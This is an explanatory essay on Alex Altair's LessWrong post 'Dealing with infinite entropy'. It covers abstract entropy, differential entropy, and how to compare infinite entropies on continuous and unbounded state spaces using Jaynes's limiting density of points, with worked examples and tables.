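# Alex Altair's "Dealing with infinite entropy": comparing entropies on continuous and unbounded state spaces

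## What does Altair mean by entropy, and why does it become infinite?

In physics, entropy governs which way heat flows and how much work an engine can get out of it. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, it sets the limit on how far a file can shrink without losing anything. Both uses depend on how many states a system could be in. The more possible states there are, the more information it takes to say which one the system is in. This works for a deck of cards, which can be in only finitely many orders, but a position or a speed can take any value in a range, and no finite amount of information can pick out one value from infinitely many.

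Alex Altair, an optimization researcher who publishes on the forum LessWrong, addressed this difficulty in "Dealing with infinite entropy" (1 March 2023). The post uses the definition of entropy from Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (October 2022). Altair had found that textbooks and encyclopedias each explained entropy for one field, and wanted a definition that would apply to any system with different states, even one without heat, energy or space.

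### Labels and questions

Altair defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from every other state in a given set. A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in, and the only thing that matters about these states is how many there are. The number of bits depends on an agreed way of describing the states, and Altair accepts that entropy is "subjective" to that extent. But no way of describing them can bring the average number of bits below a certain minimum.

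One method gives every state a label made of 0s and 1s, assigning the shortest labels first, and takes the length of a state's label as its entropy. There is one label of length zero (the empty string), two of length one and four of length two, and the number doubles with each further bit. So at most two states in any system can have an entropy of exactly 1. Altair uses this to explain why low-entropy states are rare, which is that short strings are rare. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 65.2, so a randomly scrambled cube needs a label of about 65 bits. Someone who cares about solving cubes would give the empty label to the solved cube and the next shortest labels to the twelve arrangements one quarter-turn away. Someone with other interests could assign the same labels differently. Altair thinks entropy is associated with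 disorder only because people reserve the short labels for the few states they regard as orderly.

The other method is the children's game *Guess Who?*, in which one player secretly picks a card showing a face and the other asks yes/no questions until only one card remains. Splitting the remaining cards in half with each question keeps the expected number of questions as low as possible. With 32 equally likely cards, this leaves 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes five questions. In general, n equally likely cards take log n questions (all logarithms here are base 2). Each halving is one bit, so every card in the 32-card deck has an entropy of 5 bits. Halving doesn't always give the best chance of winning, however. Nica (2016) worked out the optimal strategy for a model of the two-player game and found that the player who is behind should make bolder guesses.

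Labels seem to need fewer bits than questions. For 32 cards, the shortest labels average 103/32, or about 3.2 bits, while the questions take 5 bits. The label average is lower because it doesn't count the information about where each label ends. A player who asks for a label one bit at a time can't tell when it is complete unless the opponent can also give a third answer, "all done". The difference stays under two bits however large the deck is, so both methods give roughly log n for a large set of n items.

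A bit in this sense is a division of the possibilities and need not correspond to a physical part of the object. If a switch is on in half of a system's states, learning its position gives one bit of information. If it is on in 99% of them, learning its position gives only about 0.08 bits on average, and if it is always on, this gives no information.

### Unequal probabilities

Suppose the opponent in *Guess Who?* is fond of the card "Susan" and picks it half the time. Then "Is it Susan?" is a good first question, even though it may eliminate only one card. Altair's rule for such cases is to halve the remaining probability instead of the remaining number of cards. Here is a deck of four:

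| Card | Probability | Answers that identify it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | 1/2 | yes | 1 |
| Bernard | 1/4 | no, yes | 2 |
| Anita | 1/8 | no, no, yes | 3 |
| Tom | 1/8 | no, no, no | 3 |

The average is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 questions, compared with 2 for a player who ignores the opponent's habits and halves the deck twice. No card's list of answers is the start of another card's list, so the player always knows when to stop. Information theorists call a set of lists with this property a prefix code.

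Each card costs one question for every halving that leads from 1 down to its probability. This gives the entropy of a state,

H(x) = log 1/P(x),

and averaging over all the states gives Shannon's formula for the entropy of a distribution,

H(p) = Σ P(x) log 1/P(x).

Zhang and Sheffield (2024) arrive at Shannon's formula from the same game in *Winning Guess Who?* by asking how many questions a player needs when the opponent chooses some options more often than others.

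The average number of questions equals the formula's value only when every probability is a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Adam Scherlis, who commented on the introduction, gave the example of two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Telling them apart always takes one question, but the formula gives 0.92 bits. The formula gives a lower bound on the average number of questions per pick, and identifying long enough runs of picks together brings the average as close to that bound as one likes.

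The saving also depends on being right about how often the opponent picks each card. If the opponent picks all four equally often, the questions in the table take an average of 2.25 tries, more than halving does.

### Macrostates and negentropy

A macrostate is a set of states grouped together, usually because they share an observable property, and the individual states in it are microstates. For example, a gas has too many particles to track, so an experimenter measures its temperature instead, and all the states with that temperature form a macrostate. The entropy of a macrostate is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of its microstates. On a Rubik's Cube, the macrostate "one quarter-turn from solved" contains twelve states, so its entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

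Negentropy is the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. Altair takes the whole state space as the macrostate of maximum entropy, so the negentropy of a macrostate is the number of times the whole space must be halved to reach it. For the twelve cubes, that is 65.2 − 3.6, or about 61.6 bits. Unlike entropy, negentropy depends on the entire state space, so doubling the number of states in the system would raise the negentropy of the twelve cubes by one bit but leave their entropy unchanged.

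*Introduction to abstract entropy* already includes an infinite example, in which a macrostate makes up a quarter of an infinite state space. Its negentropy is 2 bits, although the macrostate and the whole space both contain infinitely many states. Counting states can't define a quarter of an infinite set, so "a quarter" has to mean a quarter of the probability. This fits Altair's general formula for the negentropy of a macrostate, which is the log of 1 over its probability. Two infinite entropies can therefore differ by a finite number of bits, provided something other than counting fixes the proportions.

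### The dispute over the word

Readers of the introduction liked the synthesis, but several questioned its use of the word "entropy". Scherlis argued that Altair had found the right abstract structure but applied the word to the wrong part of it. In both statistical mechanics and information theory, entropy is a property of a whole distribution, H(p). The quantity for a single state, log 1/P(x), has other names, such as "surprisal" or "self-information". Physicists speak of the entropy of a macrostate, but Scherlis pointed out that in physics a macrostate determines a probability distribution over its microstates, and the entropy is a property of that distribution.

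Altair replied that an average usually shares its name with the thing averaged. An average height is a height, so an average entropy could be an entropy. Scherlis answered that entropy is a special case because Shannon's formula uses the distribution twice, to set the number of bits for each state and to weight the average. When two different distributions are used, as in the example of the opponent who turned out to have no favorites, the resulting 2.25 bits are a cross-entropy, not an entropy. Altair responded that the introduction starts from an arbitrary assignment of labels, without a distribution, and uses probabilities only to find the assignment with the smallest average. Scherlis conceded having missed this on a first reading.

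Altair also started with single states because the definition was meant to be broad enough to include Kolmogorov complexity, which some writers call "algorithmic entropy". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, so it is defined for a single string without a probability distribution. There is some mathematical support for grouping it with entropy. According to the notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Kolmogorov complexity shares many formal properties with Shannon's entropy, and for almost every trajectory of an ergodic process (roughly, one whose long-run averages do not depend on where it starts) the complexity grows at exactly the entropy rate of the process. But having the same long-run rate does not make the two quantities the same concept, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov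 Complexity*, set out to show where the theories share a purpose and where they differ fundamentally.

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, warmly praised the introduction but was unsure about the name. His long exchange with Scherlis in the comments led towards a different unification, built on cross-entropy. That December, Soares published a related argument in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. He objects to measuring simplicity by the shortest program alone, because a function can also be simple by having a great many programs.

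Altair was open to renaming the single-state quantity and liked "description length" best, with entropy as the minimum average description length. But as of August 2026, the introduction still defined entropy for a single state.

Scherlis is right about usage, and a reader who carries Altair's vocabulary into a physics or information theory course will run into confusion. The terminology doesn't change the numbers, though. Susan still takes 1 bit and the deck still averages 1.75, and writing H(x) for the state and H(p) for the distribution keeps them apart. The choice of terminology determines which questions sound natural. Someone who reserves "entropy" for distributions will not ask how much more entropy one state has than another, but Altair needs to ask this because the research on optimization requires a number for each state.

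### From many cards to infinitely many

Each additional question doubles the number of cards a player can tell apart. A player needs five questions for 32 cards, six for 64, ten for 1,024, and about twenty for a million. The number of questions grows very slowly but without limit, so a player facing infinitely many equally likely cards would never finish.

The player is in this position when the state space is continuous, for example when the opponent can think of any real number between 0 and 1. The first question can establish which half of the interval holds the number, the second which quarter, and twenty questions can narrow it to an interval about a millionth wide. That interval still contains as many real numbers as the original. The formula for H(x) leads to the same result. If probability is spread smoothly over the interval, every exact value has probability zero, and log 1/P(x)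 grows without limit as P(x) approaches zero.

A cleverer method of description would not help. There are only countably many finite strings of 0s and 1s, meaning that one could number them first, second, third and so on, and the real numbers in an interval are too many to number in this way. One could give finite labels to a countable selection of them, as Altair notes, but almost every value would still go without. (A countably infinite state space is different, since there are enough finite labels for every state.)

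When every state has infinite entropy, entropy no longer distinguishes one state from another. Negentropy fails too, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. An opponent who strongly prefers numbers near 0 should still be easier to play against than one with no preference. This advantage is clear in the early rounds, when a few questions will usually narrow the number down to a small interval, but the current definition of entropy cannot reflect it.

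Altair needed a definition of entropy that works for continuous systems. In December 2022, between the two entropy posts, Altair published a primer on dynamical systems, the formal setting for the whole project. It defines a dynamical system as a set of states with a deterministic rule that takes each state to a next one. The set may be finite, countably infinite or uncountable. Some of the primer's examples are discrete, such as a Turing machine with its endless tape (whose states are countable as long as only finitely many squares carry marks). Many of the physical examples are continuous. Describing the state of five particles bouncing in a box takes thirty real numbers, three for the position and three for the velocity of each particle, and a double pendulum takes four. If entropy were infinite for all of these systems, it would be of little use for studying how physical systems change.

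Nature may still be grainy at some tiny scale and have only finitely many states, as one reader commented on the March 2023 post. Another replied that continuous models would still be the sensible tool as long as nobody knows the size of the grain. Altair also gives a reason that doesn't depend on physics, which is that continuous parameters are convenient even for the simplest models.

In the introduction, Altair promised later posts on continuous spaces, the second law of thermodynamics, and how the various named entropies fit together. "Dealing with infinite entropy" is the post on continuous spaces. It covers only a single real-valued parameter in some interval and leaves the full derivations to a more detailed post.

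## How does the post compare two infinite entropies?

In *Dealing with infinite entropy*, Altair tries two ways of getting a finite answer. The first counts the bits needed to locate a state within a range instead of identifying it exactly. The second keeps a separate label for every state, approximates the continuous space with a finite number of points, and tracks the entropy as that number grows. Altair starts with how mathematicians handle probability on a continuous space, because both methods rely on it.

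### Zero probabilities with a finite ratio

A dartboard contains infinitely many points, and a dart has zero probability of hitting any particular one, even though it lands somewhere. Mathematicians therefore assign probabilities to regions instead of points. They describe a distribution by its density, p(x), where the area under p(x) over an interval is the probability of landing in that interval.

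The ratio of the densities at two points measures how many times as likely one is as the other, although a density isn't itself a probability (it can be greater than 1). Suppose an opponent thinks of a number between 0 and 1, preferring small ones, with density p(x) = 2(1 − x). The density is 1.6 at 0.2 and 0.4 at 0.8, so the number has a 3.2% chance of lying within 0.01 of 0.2 and a 0.8% chance of lying within 0.01 of 0.8. If the margin shrinks from 0.01 to ε, the two chances become 2ε × 1.6 and 2ε × 0.4. Both approach zero as ε does, but the 2ε cancels from their ratio, which stays at 4. So 0.2 is four times as likely as 0.8, even though each has probability zero.

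Altair wants an equivalent for entropy: a finite number at each point that makes points comparable even though the entropy of each is infinite.

### Locating a number within a range

Real measurements have finite precision, so we can learn only the range in which a quantity lies. Altair's first method therefore counts the bits needed to find a small range containing x.

The player finds the value that cuts the probability in half and asks which side x is on. The first bit of x's label is 0 if x is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The player then repeats this with the remaining probability to get each further bit. For the opponent who prefers small numbers, the first cut falls at 0.293, and the second at either 0.134 or 0.5, depending on the first answer. The label of 0.2 begins 01 and the label of 0.8 begins 11. Any two different numbers eventually fall on opposite sides of some cut,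 so every number has its own label, but all the labels are infinitely long. Altair notes that there are other ways to assign bits, but if p is the true distribution, this method keeps the entropy as low as possible.

The player locates some numbers faster than others. After k questions, the remaining piece has probability 1/2ᵏ. Once the pieces are small enough that the density p is nearly constant across each one, the piece around x is about 1/(2ᵏ p(x)) wide. After ten questions, the piece around 0.2 is about 0.0006 wide and the piece around 0.8 is about 0.0024 wide, so the player needs two more questions to locate 0.8 as precisely.

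A fair measure should depend only on the density at x itself, so Altair rejects the simplest approach, which is to choose a fixed small range, such as 0.0001, and count the questions needed to reach it. Even a well-behaved density can fluctuate within any range one chooses. If the density were almost zero at x but had a tall peak 0.00005 away, the peak would make the whole range quick to find, and the measure would wrongly attribute the peak's probability to x.

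To get one, Altair replaces the distribution with a uniform one that has the same density everywhere as the original has at x. Altair's example is a distribution with p(1.48) = 0.25. A uniform distribution with density 0.25 must be 4 units wide, because its total area has to be 1. So a number near 1.48 is as unlikely as a number picked at random between 0 and 4. Cutting 4 units in half twice leaves an interval 1 unit wide. A uniform distribution has no fluctuations, so it does no harm to stop at a range as large as 1. Altair works out four cases:

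| Density at x | Width of the uniform distribution | Halvings to reach width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −1 |

The number of halvings is always the log of the width, and the width is 1/p(x), so

h(x) = log 1/p(x).

Altair calls this the differential entropy of x, written h(x). It is the number of bits needed to specify a range of width 1 that contains x. The lowercase h is a reminder that h(x) is not the entropy of x, just as p(x) is not the probability of x.

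The last row of the table gives −1 questions, which is not a number of questions anyone can ask. At density 2, the uniform distribution is half a unit wide, so the player already knows more than the target requires and would have to undo one halving to reach a width of 1. With a small enough target, the value is no longer negative. Reaching a range of width ε takes h(x) + log 1/ε halvings, and with ε = 1/8 the extra term is 3, so density 2 gives −1 + 3 = 2 bits. CommIT's *Connections Between Discrete and Continuous Entropy*, a teaching page from the Technical University of Berlin, has the same case as an exercise, with a uniform distribution on [0, 1/2] divided into steps of 1/8. This gives four equally likely steps, which take 2 bits to tell apart.

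Averaging h(x) over the distribution gives the differential entropy of the whole distribution:

⟨h⟩ = ∫ p(x) log 1/p(x) dx.

For an opponent with no preference among the numbers from 0 to 1, ⟨h⟩ is 0. For the opponent who prefers small numbers, it is about −0.28. The second opponent is therefore easier to play against: the player needs about 0.28 fewer questions on average, no matter how precisely they want to locate the number.

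Altair points out a drawback of ⟨h⟩, which is that it combines a distribution's width and its unevenness in one number. Consider a distribution on [0, 2] that spreads half its probability evenly over the first 0.134 units and the other half evenly over the rest. The densities are about 3.73 and 0.268, so h is −1.9 for half the probability and +1.9 for the other half. The average is 0, the same as for a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The first distribution is twice as wide, but its unevenness exactly offsets the extra width. Altair wanted to see the two contributions separately, which is one reason for trying a second method.

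### Letting the number of points grow

In the second method, Altair goes back to labeling every state and examines what happens to the entropy formula as the number of states approaches infinity. Altair approximates the continuous distribution by n points, each carrying some of the probability, and lets n increase until the points fill the interval. The points can be evenly spaced with unequal probabilities, or they can each have probability 1/n and be closer together where the density is high, or the arrangement can be something in between. Since x may not be one of the points, its entropy at each stage is that of the nearest point, log 1/Pₙ(x), where Pₙ(x) is that point's probability.

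As n grows, each chunk shrinks towards zero, so the entropy of every point still grows without limit, and so does the average. But Altair found that, for any particular way of placing the points, the result can be rearranged as

H = h + M + lim log n.

The first term, h, is the differential entropy from the first method. It depends only on the density and is finite, except when averaged over certain pathological distributions. M is also finite and depends on how one places the points as n grows. In Altair's account, M for a single value does not depend on p. The last term, log n, is the only one that becomes infinite, and it depends only on the number of points. Altair was fascinated that the infinite part of the formula has nothing to do with the distribution.

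The evenly spaced case shows where the three terms come from. If each point stands for a slice of width w, its probability is about p(x) × w, and its entropy is log 1/p(x) + log 1/w. The first part gives h. If the interval is 4 units long and has n points, then w = 4/n, so log 1/w = log n − 2. The −2 is M, which comes from the interval's length.

Two distributions on the same points share the log n term, so it drops out when one entropy is subtracted from the other:

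H₁ − H₂ = h₁ − h₂ + M₁ − M₂.

Read literally, the left side is still infinity minus infinity, and Altair deals with this in a footnote. The subtraction has to come first, while n is still finite and both entropies are ordinary numbers, and only then can n go to infinity:

H₁(x) − H₂(x) = lim (log 1/P₁,ₙ(x) − log 1/P₂,ₙ(x)).

The two distributions also have to approach the limit in the same way. If one of them got twice as many points as the other at every stage, its entropy would come out one bit too high, regardless of its shape.

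When the M terms are equal, they cancel as well, and for a single value of x the difference is

H₁(x) − H₂(x) = log 1/p₁(x) − log 1/p₂(x) = log p₂(x)/p₁(x).

The second density is in the numerator because a higher density means fewer bits. If x is twice as likely under the second distribution as under the first, identifying x takes one more bit under the first.

### Two distributions on one grid

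Divide the interval from 0 to 4 into 1,024 equal slices and put a point in the middle of each. An opponent who chooses uniformly from the whole interval could have picked any of the 1,024 points, so identifying one takes log 1,024 = 10 bits. An opponent who chooses uniformly between 0 and 1 uses only the first 256 points, and identifying one of those takes 8 bits. Adding more points gives:

| Points on [0, 4] | Uniform on [0, 4] | Uniform on [0, 1] | Difference |
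|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 8 bits | 2 bits |
| 2,048 | 11 bits | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 18 bits | 2 bits |

Each doubling of the number of points adds one bit to both entropies, so both go to infinity while the first stays 2 bits larger.

Altair's formula gives the same numbers. With 1,024 points, log n is 10 and M is −2 for both distributions. The density on [0, 4] is 1/4, so h is 2 and the total is h + M + log n = 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. The density on [0, 1] is 1, so h is 0 and the total is 0 − 2 + 10 = 8. The formula for a single value also works. At x = 0.5, log(p₂(x)/p₁(x)) = log(1 ÷ (1/4)) = 2.

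The comparison fails at x = 3, where the second distribution has zero density. Points near 3 have zero probability under that distribution for every n, so their entropy is already infinite at finite n. The difference is finite only at points where both densities are above zero.

### Skyscrapers without a ground floor

To explain how infinite quantities can differ by a finite amount, Altair imagines a world where everyone lives at the top of skyscrapers. Nobody has seen the ground, and the walls continue below the lowest point anyone has reached. The buildings may be infinitely tall, but people on one roof can still see that another is three stories lower. They can also agree to call one height the zeroth story and number the others from there.

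Each story of the building represents one bit. Going down one story halves the range in which x is known to lie. There is no bottom story, which is where an exact value would be. Story zero corresponds to a range of width 1, so differential entropy is negative for narrower ranges. Differential entropy also depends on the unit of length. Halving the unit adds one bit to every h(x), like renumbering the stories, but doesn't change the differences between entropies.

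### Are there really infinitely many states?

Altair finds it "quite plausible" that the universe has infinitely many states. When a reader suggested that nature might be discrete, one reply was "If it's possible, our math should model it." The objection to this was that mathematics rests on its own axioms and doesn't model anything until someone connects it to reality, and that a parameter for the size of the state space would cover every case anyway. The response was that evidence should set the parameter, and that nobody should start by giving a hypothesis that may be true a probability of zero.

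Altair's formula in effect has a size parameter, n. If nature has a smallest grain, n stops at some huge unknown number instead of growing forever. The log n term is then finite, but it still cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other. The difference is practically the same as when n grows forever, as long as the grain is much finer than any feature of the two densities.

Another commenter argued from physics that the universe is infinite. The commenter wrote that of the three possible geometries (flat, hyperbolic and spherical), only the spherical one is finite, and that most of the evidence points to a flat universe. The commenter added that loop quantum gravity, in which space is grainy, has difficulty reproducing general relativity where relativity is known to work. The argument from geometry is weak, because a flat universe can be finite if it wraps around, like a video game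 in which a character who exits on the right reappears on the left. An infinite universe also doesn't have to be infinitely divisible. If space were an endless grid, its positions would be countable, so each could have a finite label and the difficulty that Altair set out to solve would not arise.

Another reply is that continuous models remain the sensible tool while the size of the grain is unknown. Engineers treat fluids as continuous even though they know fluids are made of atoms. This reply is more useful because it requires no view about what the universe is made of, and Altair's method doesn't require one either.

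Altair keeps the real numbers and accepts infinite labels, because realistic models assume that nearby states have similar properties. In a comment on another thread, Altair admitted to having "a little crackpot voice" that calls the real numbers "dumb and bad" and unnecessary, but doesn't give it much time. In a footnote, Altair considers using only fractions and rejects the idea because neighboring states would have wildly different entropies. Any interval, however small, contains infinitely many fractions, but they are countable, so each could have a finite label and a finite entropy. However, the closest neighbors of a fraction with a 6-bit label would have labels of any length, and zooming in would only turn up longer ones.

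### The detailed post

The post states the formula H = h + M + lim log n without proving it. Altair left the derivations for the detailed post because the full mathematics would obscure the ideas, but seems never to have published that post. LessWrong's *Entropy* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, did not list it in June 2026, more than three years later. It was also missing in March 2026 from *Our Writings*, a list of posts by Altair's research group that included both of the earlier entropy posts.

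Altair described how this tends to happen in *Subscribe to my Inkhaven feed!* (October 2025), which announced a month of daily blogging at a writing retreat. Trying to set out a complete understanding of a subject, Altair wrote, amounts to writing a book. Breaking off a small piece sometimes works, but "almost all of the time" Altair gives up and never publishes the draft. The announcement illustrates this with a sprawling mathematical diagram, labeled as everything Altair wanted to say in the entropy sequence, and a small part cut from its center, labeled as what the first post ended up saying.

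For evenly spaced points, the missing derivation takes only the few lines given above. But Altair makes the broader claim that the entropy can "always" be put into the same form once one has chosen how to place the points, with an M that is finite and, for a single value, independent of p. The post also doesn't explain what happens when one compares the average entropies of two distributions instead of their entropies at a single value. Altair mentions only "an interesting subtlety" and saves it for the detailed post, "or perhaps as an exercise for the reader".

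## When does the comparison hold, and what happens on unbounded spaces?

In *Dealing with infinite entropy*, Altair describes M only as a finite term that depends on how one takes the limit. Older mathematics has a formula for M that shows when two entropies are comparable and also solves the exercise about averages.

### A formula for M

Let m(x) be the point density, so that the area under m over an interval is the share of the n points lying there as n grows. Near x there are about n·m(x) points per unit of length, and each point stands for a slice about 1/(n·m(x)) wide. The point's probability is the density p(x) times that width, or p(x)/(n·m(x)). Taking the log of 1 over this probability gives

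H(x) = log 1/p(x) + log m(x) + log n.

The first term is h(x) and the last is Altair's log n, so M = log m(x). Evenly spaced points on an interval of length L have m = 1/L everywhere, so M = −log L. For the interval from 0 to 4, M is the −2 in the earlier example.

Averaging H(x) over p gives

H(p) = log n − ∫ p(x) log p(x)/m(x) dx.

The integral is the relative entropy (or KL divergence) of p from m, which is zero when p and m are equal and positive otherwise. The entropy of p is log n minus this relative entropy, so it reaches its maximum, log n, when p matches the density of the points.

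In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave this integral, with its minus sign, as the correct measure of information for a continuous distribution, and referred to lectures from 1963 for the derivation. Jaynes objected that Shannon's differential entropy "is not the result of any derivation", because Shannon had simply replaced the sum in the discrete formula with an integral. Jaynes started from discrete points and increased their number, as Altair's second method does, and called m their limiting density. *Differential Shannon and Rényi Entropies Revisited* (Mishura and Ralchenko, 2025) restates the result and keeps the log n term. The formula for averages is therefore about sixty years old, but Jaynes did not need the entropy of a single state, which is the quantity Altair wants.

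The averaged formula is exact for any finite n if we use slices instead of points. If we cut the interval into n slices, each containing 1/n of m, then log n minus the entropy of the slices' probabilities under p equals the relative entropy of those probabilities with respect to the uniform distribution over the slices. Montasser (2022), in *Information and Coding Theory*, explains that mathematicians define relative entropy on a continuous space as the least upper bound of such finite comparisons, so finer slices can bring the value as close to the integral as we like.

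Altair's claim that the entropy can "always" take the form h + M + log n is too strong, however. The derivation assumes that each point carries the probability of its slice, but Altair requires only that the discrete distributions converge to p. Suppose the odd-numbered points carry one and a half times the probability of their slices and the even-numbered points carry half. Every interval still gets the right probability in the limit. But as n grows, the point nearest x may keep switching between odd and even, so that its entropy keeps changing by log 3, or about 1.58 bits, and M never settles on a value.

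### The same points, not the same recipe

One of the schemes Altair permits gives every point the same probability, 1/n, and packs the points more closely where p is high. The point density is then p, so M = log p(x). This cancels h(x), so every state of every distribution has entropy log n.

For the opponents who choose uniformly from [0, 4] and from [0, 1], this scheme puts 1,024 points on each range and gives both opponents 10 bits. The 2-bit difference disappears because the narrower range has four times as many points per unit of length. The scheme also contradicts Altair's statement that M for a single value doesn't depend on p. "Taking the limit in the same way" must therefore mean using the same point density for both distributions, not just following the same procedure.

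Different point densities do have one use. If evenly spaced points cover only a distribution's own interval, of length L, the formula gives

⟨h⟩ = log L − (relative entropy of p from the uniform distribution on that interval).

This separates width from unevenness, as Altair wanted. The lopsided distribution on [0, 2] in the earlier example gains 1 bit from its width and loses 1 bit to its unevenness, so its ⟨h⟩ is 0.

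### The exercise about averages

The M terms that cancel at a single x need not cancel between averages, because each distribution weights the values of x differently:

H(p₁) − H(p₂) = ⟨h₁⟩ − ⟨h₂⟩ + ∫ (p₁(x) − p₂(x)) log m(x) dx.

If m is uniform on an interval that contains both distributions, log m is a constant. The integral is then zero, since p₁ and p₂ both total 1. For any other m it can be large enough to reverse the comparison. Take the opponent with no preference among the numbers from 0 to 1 and the one who prefers small numbers, with density 2(1 − x):

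| Point density m(x) | No preference | Prefers small numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (evenly spaced) | log n | log n − 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2x (crowded towards 1) | log n − 0.44 | log n − 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 2(1 − x) (crowded towards 0) | log n − 0.44 | log n | −0.44 |

When the points are denser near 0, there are more small numbers to tell apart, so the opponent who prefers small numbers becomes the harder one to play against.

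Another way to compare averages is to weight both entropies by p₁. The M terms then cancel at every x, and the result is minus the relative entropy of p₁ from p₂, regardless of which points are used. If p₁ describes the opponent with no preference, the result is −0.44 bits. A player who prepares for the opponent who prefers small numbers but faces the one with no preference will need about 0.44 extra questions on average.

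### Units and coordinates

A change of unit adds the same constant to every h(x), so the differences between them stay the same. Switching from metres to millimetres, for example, adds log 1,000, or about 9.97 bits.

A change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others is more serious. If X is uniform on [0, 1], its differential entropy is 0, but X² has a differential entropy of 1 − 1/ln 2, or about −0.44 bits. Montasser points out that describing the same random disks by their diameters, radii or areas gives a different value each time.

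Changing the scale also changes the differences between averages. Points evenly spaced in x² have density 2x in x, which is the middle row of the table. If the opponents are choosing disks and a player switches from measuring diameters to measuring areas, the difference between the opponents' averages grows from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, even though the opponents choose disks the same way as before.

Altair's formula for a single value holds up better. A change of coordinates divides p₁ and p₂ by the same factor at x, so log p₂(x)/p₁(x) stays the same. But this protects only comparisons of one state under two distributions. For two states under one distribution, the difference is

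H(x) − H(y) = log p(y)/p(x) + log m(x)/m(y),

and it does depend on the points. Earlier, 0.8 took two more bits than 0.2. With points evenly spaced by area, it takes four.

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats the continuous case as a limit of many small regions, with "a few new effects", including the dependence of entropy on coordinates. This dependence mattered little to Shannon's own theory, which was concerned with the rate at which a channel carries information. That rate is a difference between two entropies, and Shannon could write it as the average of a single logarithm, log P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y)), where x is the signal sent and y the signal received. Changing coordinates multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Shannon noted that this form also has a value in some cases where subtracting the entropies would give infinity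 minus infinity.

Mishura and Ralchenko instead propose alternatives to entropy that are always positive, such as the average of |log p(x)|, because they find it illogical for a random quantity to have zero entropy. That average would not suit Altair's purpose, because it equals 1 bit for uniform distributions of width 1/2 and width 2, although locating a number in the wider one takes two more questions.

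### Choosing the points

Relative entropy doesn't depend on coordinates, because p and m change together and their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose m, which Jaynes called "a practical difficulty" whenever the continuous space had not come from an obvious limiting process. He also showed that with no information about x except its range, the method gives m itself as the probability distribution. Choosing m therefore means deciding what distribution describes complete ignorance, which statisticians had argued about for two centuries.

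Jaynes's answer was to look for changes that leave the problem unchanged. Suppose two observers want to estimate the rate of a random event, and their watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they are in the same position and should use the same function m. The only function that works for both is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate. It gives the range from 1 to 2 the same weight as the range from 10 to 20.

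Sometimes physics determines which unit of volume to use. Baez (2024) explains in *What Is Entropy?* that Planck's constant provides one in the space of positions and momenta, and that even a classical gas has no defined entropy without it. With this unit, hydrogen at room temperature and pressure has about 23 bits of entropy per molecule.

Jaynes's 1/λ, though, has an infinite total over all positive rates, so it can't give the fraction of the n points that lies in each region. Even spacing has the same problem when the state space is unbounded.

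### Infinitely many separate states

Some spaces, such as the whole numbers, go on forever but aren't infinitely divisible. Each number with nonzero probability then has finite entropy, and no limit is needed. If an opponent picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, the number k takes k questions to identify, and the average is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + … = 2 bits.

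The entropy, or average number of questions, can also be infinite. *Infinite Shannon entropy* (Baccetti and Visser, 2012) considers probabilities proportional to 1/(k (ln k)^(1+u)). These expressions have a finite sum for every u above 0, but the entropy is finite only when u is above 1. At u = 1, every pick takes finitely many questions, but the average number is infinite.

Their general test is to list the states from most to least probable and average log k, where k is a state's place in the list. The entropy is finite exactly when this average is. The state in place k has probability at most 1/k, because the k − 1 states before it are at least as probable, so its entropy is at least log k. Finite entropy therefore implies a finite average.

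This infinity grows very slowly. At u = 1, squaring the number of states one counts adds only about 0.47 bits in the long run. But it doesn't reliably cancel when we subtract one entropy from another. Suppose two opponents use these same probabilities, except that where one picks k, the other picks k². They are equally hard to play against, because relabeling the cards doesn't change the number of questions. Altair's footnote prescribes a procedure for continuous spaces, which here would mean cutting both lists off at the same large number, subtracting one entropy from the other, and only then letting the cutoff grow. The opponent who picks k then comes out 0.47 bits harder, entirely because of the cutoff. If the other opponent used k⁴ instead, the difference would be about 0.95 bits.

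### The whole real line

No uniform distribution covers the whole real line, because spreading a total probability of 1 evenly over an infinite length leaves a density of zero. Mishura and Ralchenko avoid this problem for the normal distribution by using a window from −N to N with steps of 1/N, so the window widens as the steps shrink. They show that the entropy grows like log N. This grid has n = 2N² steps, so log n grows twice as fast as the entropy, and M must fall to offset the difference. With N = 1,024 and a standard deviation of 1, n is 2²¹ and the entropy is about 12.05 bits, the sum of h = 2.05, log n = 21 and M = −11. As N grows, M goes to minus infinity. Altair's claim that M is finite therefore fails for evenly spaced points on the whole line, but two distributions on the same grid still share M, so it still cancels.

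It is simpler to ignore the number of points and fix the width of the bins, Δ. The entropy of the binned distribution is then approximately

⟨h⟩ + log 1/Δ,

and two distributions in the same bins share the second term. Alfréd Rényi proved in 1959 that the approximation becomes exact as Δ shrinks, provided that ⟨h⟩ exists and that rounding the variable down to a whole number leaves something with finite entropy.

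The normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has ⟨h⟩ = ½ log 2πe, or about 2.05 bits. The standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, has ⟨h⟩ = log 4π, or about 3.65 bits. Both meet Rényi's condition, so in fine bins the Cauchy distribution takes about 1.6 more bits on average. Having no mean doesn't matter here, because log |x| grows slowly enough that its average is still finite.

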